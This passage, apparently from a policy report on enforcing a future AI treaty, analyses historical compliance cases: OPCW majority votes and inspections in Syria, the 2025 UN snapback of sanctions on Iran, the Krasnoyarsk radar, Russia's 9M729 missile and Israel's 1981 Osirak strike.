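Five weeks later a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people. The joint investigation held the Syrian government responsible. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three attempts to renew the investigation's mandate, and the investigation closed. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government.

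Russia had pressed Syria to disarm in 2013, but in 2017 it shielded Syria from investigation. Both policies are easier to understand if Russia's aim throughout was to protect Assad. Disarmament protected him from American bombing, and the investigation could have led to sanctions against him.

### Majority votes at the OPCW

No state has a veto at the OPCW. The Conference of the States Parties seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the Executive Council can act with 28 votes. Western governments used these rules to continue the work that Russia had stopped in the UN Security Council.

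| Date and body | Decision | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016, Executive Council | Condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and ordered extra inspections | 28–4 |
| June 2018, Conference | Gave the secretariat the task of identifying perpetrators | 82–24 |
| July 2020, Executive Council | Gave Syria 90 days to correct its breaches | 29–3 |
| April 2021, Conference | Suspended Syria's voting rights and eligibility for office | 87–15 |
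| November 2023, Conference | Recommended that states block certain chemical exports to Syria | 69–10 |
| July 2026, Executive Council | Restored Syria's rights | Consensus |

The 2018 vote made the biggest practical difference. Britain led the campaign for it after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned there that March. The secretariat then formed the Investigation and Identification Team, which could name those responsible for attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not covered. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Later reports blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma.

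Russia and Syria argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame. The text doesn't mention such a power, but it requires the Conference to act to promote the treaty's "object and purpose", which gave supporters of attribution a reasonable legal basis. The dispute left a lasting split. Trapp writes that the OPCW had managed compliance problems well until the attacks in Syria, when geopolitical interests polarised its governing bodies.

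It is harder to show that naming the perpetrators prevented any attacks. Chemical attacks had almost stopped by the time the team published its first report, mainly because the government had retaken most of the areas it had been attacking. The main benefit was a record that members could act on without the Security Council. The secretariat also passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

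In July 2020, the Executive Council acted on that record by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any weapons it still had, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this in that time. Under the treaty, the Conference can restrict the rights of a member that fails to meet such a request.

In April 2021 France proposed the suspension on behalf of 46 countries, according to the Oman Observer. Thirty-four countries abstained, and abstentions don't count as votes under the OPCW's rules. The two-thirds majority depended on that rule, because the 87 countries in favor were slightly less than two-thirds of the 136 that took part.

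Syria could no longer vote in either governing body, run for a seat on the Executive Council or serve as an officer of the organisation's bodies. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and that all its obligations continued. No member had received this penalty before. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, which seems fair, because Syria had been losing the votes anyway and completed none of the required measures while Assad remained in power. The Conference's 2023 export recommendation could have hurt Syria more, but each government could decide what to block.

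Majority voting therefore let OPCW members investigate and condemn Syria despite Russia's opposition, but it did not let them force Syria to disarm. An AI treaty body could similarly avoid a veto if its founding text allowed majority decisions and stated its purpose broadly. It would need stronger penalties than the loss of voting rights, such as restrictions on chips or cloud services that members had agreed in advance to apply.

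### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW's then Director-General, Fernando Arias, to Damascus in February 2025, and he called the visit a "reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites the next month.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026, the date of the latest official count, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and found a chemical warfare agent in corroding buried barrels. They were also waiting for an explanation of how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Security threats had forced the team out of the country for several weeks in the spring.

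That May, inspectors made the most important discovery when they found dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites in coastal and central Syria, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. According to Global Issues, the British delegate told the Security Council that this was further proof of Assad's deception, while the Russian delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

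On 15 June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Inspectors found more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

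Despite these discoveries, the 2013 deal was not a failure, because it removed a large chemical arsenal from a country where the Islamic State group would soon control large areas. But the part that stayed hidden was enough to kill people for years, and its full size is still unknown. France warned in June that the finds were only beginning to show its extent.

Syria regained its full rights in the OPCW on 9 July 2026, though it had not met the conditions the Conference set in 2021. The Director-General first had to confirm that Syria had completed every measure demanded in 2020, and most of the questions about its declaration were still open. The Conference bypassed this requirement in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and stated that this set no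 precedent. On the day it restored them, the Council also approved arrangements for verifying storage facilities at Al-Qutayfah and Homs.

That was a sensible compromise. Holding a cooperative government to the original test could have punished it for years because its predecessor had destroyed records. Iraq never received comparable credit for partial compliance. Still, restoring the rights rewarded cooperation that came from a change of government, so it offers little evidence on whether suspension can change the behaviour of a government that is still cheating.

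### Whether a challenge inspection would have helped

Greengarden argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018, since intelligence good enough to target three sites with more than 100 missiles was also good enough to send inspectors there. One of the sites was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, where two recent OPCW inspections had found no sign of a breach.

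Those inspections were weak evidence that Syria was innocent. The Executive Council had ordered them in 2016 and demanded unrestricted access to every building. On 19 January 2017, Syria learned that a team would arrive ten days later. It then postponed the visit on security grounds, and inspectors did not get in until 25 February. Syria therefore had five weeks to prepare, compared with about five days under the challenge procedure, and the inspectors still did not see every area.

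Syria's supporters were also far short of the 31 votes they needed to block a challenge inspection, since only four Executive Council members had opposed the 2016 decision. The discoveries of 2026 confirmed that there were weapons to find.

However, a challenge inspection would have given inspectors few rights they didn't already have. The 2013 decisions let them go to any suspected site, and Syria obstructed them without serious consequences. There is no obvious reason it would have respected another legal right to enter the same buildings. The war also gave Syria an excuse for delay. After the Douma attack, OPCW inspectors took two weeks to reach the site, which by then was under Syrian and Russian control. A challenge inspection at a place like Barzah might have found only chlorine, which would have proved little.

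Choosing the right site would also have been difficult. The new government's documents and help made the 2026 breakthrough possible, but even with them inspectors had visited only a fraction of the suspected sites after more than a year. A single inspection in 2018 could easily have missed the hidden bombs and given Assad a favourable report to publicise.

The sceptics are probably right that a challenge inspection would not have disarmed Syria. But the case for requesting one became stronger in November 2018, when OPCW inspectors returned to Barzah and took a sample containing a chemical on the treaty's control lists. Syria never adequately explained the finding. A government could have cited it to request an inspection of the research centre's other sites without exposing its own intelligence. If Syria had refused, the Executive Council would have had grounds in early 2019 to demand that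 Syria correct its breaches, over a year before the Council made that demand.

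## The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

Majority voting at the OPCW overcame Russia's opposition but produced only weak penalties. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied instead on the Security Council's binding sanctions, and they let a permanent member use its veto to restore those sanctions but not to block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked this snapback procedure in 2025. They and the UN Secretariat say the sanctions returned on schedule, while Russia and China deny that they returned. As a result, no working UN body oversees the sanctions.

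### How the reversed veto works

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Among other limits, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and enrich it to no more than 3.67%. Six days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, the Council's earlier sanctions ended.

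With the sanctions lifted, Western governments would need a new resolution to punish Iran if it later cheated, and Russia or China could veto it. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 address this problem. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

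The snapback resolution proposes to continue sanctions relief, so a veto ends the relief, whereas a veto of an ordinary sanctions resolution blocks the penalty. Sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes or if the Council never votes. The accusing state decides whether the breach is significant and does not need a non-compliance finding from the IAEA. Germany, which has no permanent seat, has the same right to give notice of a breach as the United States or China.

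In theory, this procedure would work even against a permanent member, because the accused could not veto the return of sanctions on itself. That would suit an AI treaty between the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine either agreeing to it. Iran agreed because it was already under sanctions and wanted relief. An AI treaty would have no earlier sanctions to restore, so its parties would have to write the penalties in advance, perhaps a ban on selling advanced chips to the offender, and leave them dormant.

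A snapback notice brings back all the old provisions unless the Council decides otherwise, so a participant can't use it to impose a small penalty for a small breach. Iran also stated in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. A government that used snapback therefore had to be ready to lose the JCPOA. Under the resolution, the accusing state can stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

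The right to give notice also had an end date. Under paragraph 8, the resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption day, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned.

### The deal's own dispute steps

The JCPOA has a separate procedure for complaints, which a participant is supposed to use before going to the Council. It starts in the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants. The copy of the agreement published by the German Foreign Office gives these time limits:

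| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both at once consider it | 15 | 30 |
| The Joint Commission considers the Advisory Board's opinion | 5 | 35 |
| The Security Council votes on keeping sanctions lifted | 30 | 65 |

A determined participant could thus restore sanctions in 65 days, which is shorter than a 100-day AI training run. But the participants can extend the first two stages by consensus, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, notes that such an extension can last indefinitely. The Advisory Board's opinion is not binding, so an accusing state that remains dissatisfied after these steps can still go to the Council.

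### The American attempt of 2020

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, the United States cited no evidence of Iranian non-compliance, and Iran continued to comply fully for another year.

In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to end that October. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the proposal. Within a week the United States gave notice of Iran's non-performance under Resolution 2231, more than two years after leaving the deal the resolution endorsed.

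The American argument had some merit. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), Kelly Craft, the American ambassador to the UN, pointed out that paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". Paragraph 11 then gives the right of notice to any "JCPOA participant State". Craft argued that the drafters had added the word "State" to exclude the European Union and could just as easily have excluded countries that left. She also argued that the JCPOA was a political arrangement without legal force, so the United States broke no law by leaving it and kept all its rights under the resolution.

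Most of the Council read "participant" more naturally, as a state still taking part. Thirteen of the other fourteen members told the Council's president that the American notice had no effect. Nobody put forward the required resolution, and the president declined to act. The United States announced in September that UN sanctions had returned, but Guterres said he could not proceed while their status was uncertain, and few governments applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

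The drafters made the return of sanctions automatic once a participant gave notice, but they did not specify who would settle a dispute over whether a notice was valid. In 2020 the other members settled such a dispute by ignoring the notice. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would need to specify who can trigger them and whether a party that withdraws from or violates the treaty keeps that right.

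### The European notice of 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom filed a complaint under its dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. They did not go to the Security Council for another five and a half years. For much of that time they were trying to save the deal, and snapback would probably have ended it. Talks on bringing the United States back into the deal failed in 2022.

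Meanwhile, Iran's programme grew far beyond the limits. The three countries' UN envoys, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), forwarded a notice signed by their foreign ministers in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*. The ministers listed about 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. They also cited enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal prohibited it, and the loss of inspectors' wider access. In a letter earlier that month, published by the UK government (2025), they put the stockpile at more than 40 times the limit. The limit is 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The IAEA counts only the uranium, so 8,400 kilograms is about 41 times the limit.

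The three governments had to decide before 18 October, when their right to restore sanctions would expire. After that, new sanctions would need Russian and Chinese consent. The three governments also had reason to finish before October, when Russia would hold the Council's presidency, because the American attempt had shown how much a president's refusal to act could matter.

Before giving notice, the three governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. The offer stood for the 30 days after they gave notice on 28 August. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, including at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. But the three governments wanted inspectors to gain access in practice.

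On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. In this, the reversed veto's only real test, the resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.

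Russia and China had also proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) shows that their text was ready for a vote on the day the Europeans gave notice. They delayed the vote until 26 September, when the same four members supported the extension and nine again opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Slovenia objected that the extension set no precise conditions for Iran to meet, and Sierra Leone wanted steps with dates attached. Given these objections, both governments might have supported a stricter text, so Iran and its partners may have missed an opportunity.

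The 30 days ended at midnight Greenwich time on the night of 27 September, when it was still early evening in New York, so some accounts date the return of sanctions to the 27th and others to the 28th.

### Did the sanctions legally return?

Russia, China and Iran say that the European notice was invalid and that UN sanctions therefore remain lifted. Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, reviews their main arguments in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

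Critics of the snapback argue first that the Europeans skipped the JCPOA's dispute steps. *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025) conveys a Russian foreign ministry statement that the Joint Commission never met to consider the Europeans' complaint of January 2020. Sedehi accepts this account. The Europeans reply that the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the deal, acknowledged the complaint the day they filed it, and that the participants agreed to allow more time. They add that the Joint Commission met on 26 February 2020 and recorded serious concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments, and that ministers met that December. *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, a timeline by the American monitoring project Iran Watch, also shows that the complaint was under way and that the discussion was extended indefinitely on 4 February 2020.

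This evidence suggests that the Europeans started the dispute process. It is less clear whether they finished it, since the ministers discussed sanctions relief as well as Iran's breaches, and an indefinite extension is not obviously a failed attempt to resolve a complaint. The Europeans also have a consistency problem, because when Iran began exceeding the limits, they rejected its justification partly on the grounds that it had not exhausted the same steps. Iran says it had exhausted them. According to its Foreign Ministry, Iran triggered the procedure on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal, and obtained a Joint Commission meeting that month and a ministerial meeting in July.

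The Europeans' better answer is that Resolution 2231 doesn't make using the JCPOA's procedures a condition of snapback. Paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant state, and paragraph 10 "encourages" participants to use those procedures first. Russia, China and Iran respond that the JCPOA is annexed to the resolution, so the Council must have meant states to read the two together. This is a reasonable way to interpret a legal text, but the Council used the word "decides" where it wanted to create an obligation, and it didn't use that word for the procedures in paragraph 10.

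Another argument is that the Europeans acted in bad faith. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that the Cairo agreement had addressed European concerns about inspections. He also said he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart two days before the vote of 26 September, and that American pressure had overturned it. The French ambassador, however, said that Iran would not commit to specific steps or disclose where its roughly 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. Iran had made a real concession in Cairo, but an agreement on how to inspect meant little until inspections took place. The resolution also does not require the accusing state to accept a partial offer.

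Iran and its partners also invoke the principle of clean hands, under which a state that breaks an agreement can't claim rights under it. They say the Europeans went along with American sanctions and kept some of their own after 18 October 2023, when the deal called for lifting them. The complaint has some substance. European companies left Iran after 2018 because they feared American penalties, and a payment channel European governments set up to protect trade completed only one transaction before it closed. Those governments argue that Iran's breaches justified keeping the sanctions in 2023. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on clean-hands grounds, and Sedehi suggests that Iran would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith.

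China adds that the American withdrawal deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left it no choice but to reduce its compliance. This is a fair account of how the crisis began, but it explains Iran's first steps beyond the deal's limits better than it explains enrichment to 60%. It matters more for judging who ruined the deal than for deciding whether the snapback notice was valid, because paragraph 11 makes no exception for a breach that another country provoked.

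Finally, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended permanently. This argument depends on the others, because a valid snapback in September would already have cancelled the expiry under paragraph 9. If the snapback was invalid, the resolution expired on schedule.

The text favours the Europeans, but the doubts about the dispute steps are serious enough that a government wanting to ignore the sanctions could cite them. No court has settled the matter. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored and has put the old sanctions list back on its website, which Russia says breaches the neutrality the UN Charter requires of UN staff. The same kind of notice failed in 2020, when thirteen Security Council members and the Secretary-General would not act on it, and succeeded in 2025, when a majority and the Secretariat supported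 it. Automatic sanctions seem to need nearly as much political support as ordinary ones, even if they don't need Russian or Chinese votes.

### A committee that cannot act

The old resolutions revived the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006. All fifteen Council members sit on it. Its job is to add and remove names from the sanctions list, grant exemptions and follow up on reports of violations. The committee decides by consensus. Its chair circulates a proposal, which takes effect if no member objects within ten days. Even a meeting's agenda requires consensus, so any member can stop the committee from working.

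Supporters of the sanctions have had more success in the full Council, where nobody can veto procedural questions. In March 2026 they won a vote to discuss the committee by 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. In June they won another by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes the June meeting, where the American representative complained that two members were blocking delivery of the committee's regular 90-day report. Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General set up temporary reporting by UN staff, which might have kept the Council partly informed, but the permanent members repeated their positions on whether the sanctions existed.

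The need for consensus also left the revived panel of experts without members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026, a day after the IAEA Board voted to refer Iran to the Council, Western governments tried again to revive the committee, but Russia and China opposed the attempt (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The Russian and Chinese veto on 17 September then ensured that the panel's mandate would expire on 26 September.

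That veto had little immediate effect because the panel had never started work, but it removed the legal basis for appointing experts later. The United States then said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and would focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu. Russia and China can obstruct both. The UN list still contains only names from before the deal, and Iran has had a decade to set up new front companies.

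When sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could re-create the UN's panel of experts. Snapback has failed that test, which is a little harsh because governments can enforce sanctions without UN experts. The failure still reflects the main flaw in the design, which is that the negotiators reversed the veto for one vote and left the usual rules in place for everything needed afterwards. They could have written permanent monitors into the original resolution and let the Secretary-General choose them. An AI treaty that copied snapback would need a similar provision for its inspectors, or the accused state's allies could block their work just after the penalties took effect.

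### Effects on trade and oil

The restored UN sanctions cover arms, nuclear and missile work, and the assets of listed people and firms, but not purchases of Iranian oil. The American ambassador accurately called them "narrowly scoped". Any large fall in Iran's trade would therefore probably have to come from other measures.

Most of the damage to Iran's trade came before snapback, because the United States had applied much broader sanctions since 2018. It threatens to cut foreign banks, shippers and oil buyers off from the American market, and it needs no UN resolution to do so. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million in 2020, then recovered to roughly 1.5 million or more, nearly all sold to China at a discount. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €20 billion in 2017 to less than €5 billion in 2024.

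Iran's oil exports did not fall comparably after September 2025. Tanker-tracking estimates suggest they stayed high for the rest of the year. China, the main customer, denied that the UN sanctions had returned, and they would not have stopped its purchases anyway. Figures from 2026 are little help in measuring snapback's effect, because war broke out at the end of February and disrupted shipping in the Gulf.

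Snapback affected governments that apply UN sanctions but not American ones. The EU restored its own broad sanctions within two days, including a ban on importing Iranian oil, although it had bought almost none for years. Turkey froze the assets of Iranian people and organisations within days. These measures closed some remaining channels for doing business with Iran, and would make it harder for Iran to rebuild trade with Europe if the United States eased its sanctions.

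Iran's currency fell to a record low of more than 1.1 million rials to the dollar around the day the sanctions returned. Traders may have expected tighter enforcement, but they also had reason to fear another war, and the rial had been losing value for years. At most, the fall shows that snapback worried people in Iran, which is some evidence that it worked as a threat.

Arms sales are a better test of the UN sanctions because the main suspected violator is a permanent member of the Security Council. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports American accusations that Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range missiles from Iran and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is true, the embargo did not stop Russia from arming Iran four months after it was restored. Without independent experts to check the claim, other governments have to decide whether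 to believe the United States, which has an interest in the answer.

The United States has meanwhile kept up its own pressure on Iran. On the day of the veto, the Treasury and State Departments announced sanctions on two companies that they accused of helping Iran use digital currencies to evade restrictions, AP reported. The US could have done this without snapback, so such measures should not count as evidence that the UN sanctions work.

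### Effects on inspections

Snapback seems to have helped inspections most before it took effect. Twelve days after the European notice, Iran signed the Cairo agreement, and Araghchi warned that Iran would consider the agreement void if UN sanctions returned. The notice was probably not the only reason Iran signed, but the timing and the warning suggest that Iran wanted to avoid snapback.

Once the sanctions were back, the threat of restoring them no longer provided leverage. Araghchi said in early October that the Cairo agreement could no longer serve as a basis for cooperation, and Iran formally ended it in November after the IAEA Board demanded full compliance. The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if sanctions returned, but it did not leave in the year that followed.

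Snapback was only partly to blame for the breakdown. Iran had ended the JCPOA's extra inspections in 2021, and the attacks had already damaged the sites and given Iran a reason to keep inspectors away. The Europeans also had limited time, because their right to restore sanctions was about to expire. A short extension tied to dates for inspecting the bombed sites might have preserved the threat of sanctions and tested Iran's promise. Russia and China did not propose such terms, and Iran did not accept the European ones.

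## Enforcement by states themselves: bargaining, withdrawal and air strikes

Snapback let a veto restore sanctions rather than block them, but it still worked through the Security Council. States have also dealt with suspected breaches on their own, either because no treaty body could compel the other side or because they were unwilling to wait for one to act. The United States negotiated the removal of an illegal Soviet radar, and it left a treaty when it could not do the same with a Russian missile. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States later bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

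### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles. A state could build interceptor missiles quickly and in secret, but the large radars that track incoming warheads took five to seven years to build and were visible to satellites. The treaty therefore restricted the radars, including by requiring new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

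In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Its receiver building reached a height of about 80 metres. Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, but it faced the horizon and could not scan the sky directly overhead.

Pentagon officials suspected that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to support a nationwide missile defence. Former Soviet officials later gave a more ordinary explanation, which Koch and colleagues report with some caution. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost. The Soviet government knew that the radar broke the treaty but expected the United States to treat the breach as a technicality.

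The treaty's joint commission made no progress, because neither delegation could depart from its government's position. From 1985 ministers and presidents took over, and the Soviet offers improved. The Soviet Union first offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped upgrading its own radars in Greenland and England. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, then offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty. In September 1988 he suggested turning the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected each offer and insisted on demolition. A year later Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October 1989 his foreign minister publicly called it a "clear violation".

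Demolition was slow. By early 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five, and the United States had agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory. No factory seems to have opened, and satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar is gone.

The main American leverage was the promise of new treaties, but Washington used it inconsistently. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan said compliance with old agreements was an essential condition for new ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. In August 1988 the United States said it could not conclude START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar existed. It relaxed that condition in 1990, after the Soviet Union promised to demolish the radar, and the two countries signed START in 1991. Koch and colleagues give more credit to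 six years of steady pressure at the highest level, and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and more control over his military.

American restraint probably also helped. The Defense Department wanted to declare the radar a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected, and Reagan never made the declaration. The Soviet Union, which valued the treaty, could therefore still save it by giving up the radar.

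### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, Coats said, and then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

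For more than three years the United States did not name the missile in public, partly to protect its sources, and Russia said it did not know what the accusation was about. After Washington named it in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result.

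American pressure was fairly light. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile and began research on a similar weapon, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test one. By the end of 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers and journalists and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because a missile's range cannot be measured by looking at its canister.

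The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a land-based cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned. Russia kept the 9M729 and could now deploy it legally. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the missile at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the American accusation was correct, but withdrawal did not reverse the breach.

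### Why Russia kept the missile and the Soviet Union gave up the radar

The case against the radar was much easier to make because anyone could see where it stood and which way it faced. The Soviet Union was left with the implausible claim that it was for tracking satellites. The dispute over the 9M729 was about its range, and the best evidence was American intelligence that Washington did not want to publish. On-site inspection might not have settled either case. Members of the US Congress toured the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 and decided that it was not yet a violation because it was unfinished. A breach of a compute limit would be more like the missile case, because satellites could not settle the disputed fact.

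The radar was also easier to give up than the 9M729. It had never operated, and Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending anyway. The 9M729 was in service, and President Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while several of its neighbours built missiles of the same range.

The United States also had more to offer in the 1980s. Washington and Moscow both wanted START then, but after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 they had little to trade. By 2018 Washington was no longer sure that it wanted to save the INF Treaty. American officials gave China as a second reason for leaving, because most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty barred the United States from deploying. A threat to withdraw gives a violator little reason to comply if it would be content to see the treaty end, and even less if the accuser would be too.

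The United States could safely wait six years for the Soviet Union to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach, because the radar was useful only as part of a much larger defence system that would have taken years to build. But when the United States waited nearly five years between publicly accusing Russia and giving notice of withdrawal, Russia finished testing the missile and deployed it in that time.

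### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. Striking before the reactor was running avoided spreading radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously rejected that claim in Resolution 487 and strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The United States voted for the resolution only after sanctions were left out, so Israel suffered little lasting penalty.

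*Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by Braut-Hegghammer, examines the effects of the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Before the attack, Iraqi scientists had looked at ways to reach a weapon, but the state had no organised programme to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and had him lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza exaggerated other things, so his figures may be too high, but inspectors found a very large programme in 1991.

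The new programme was also harder to detect. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tuwaitha complex, where Osirak had stood, but they looked only at declared material and missed enrichment research elsewhere on the site. Making plutonium secretly at Osirak would have been hard, because French technicians were due to work there for years and inspectors would have counted the fuel.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, finding that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. There is also evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured recordings and documents to show that he had talked since the late 1970s about how nuclear weapons would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel. He might therefore have started a secret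 programme even without the raid, especially during his long war with Iran.

The claim that the raid ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions is hard to defend. By 1991 Iraq was probably only a few years from a weapon, and it took a lost war and intrusive inspections to stop it. The raid may have delayed Iraq, but nobody used the delay to get better inspections.

### Syria, 2007

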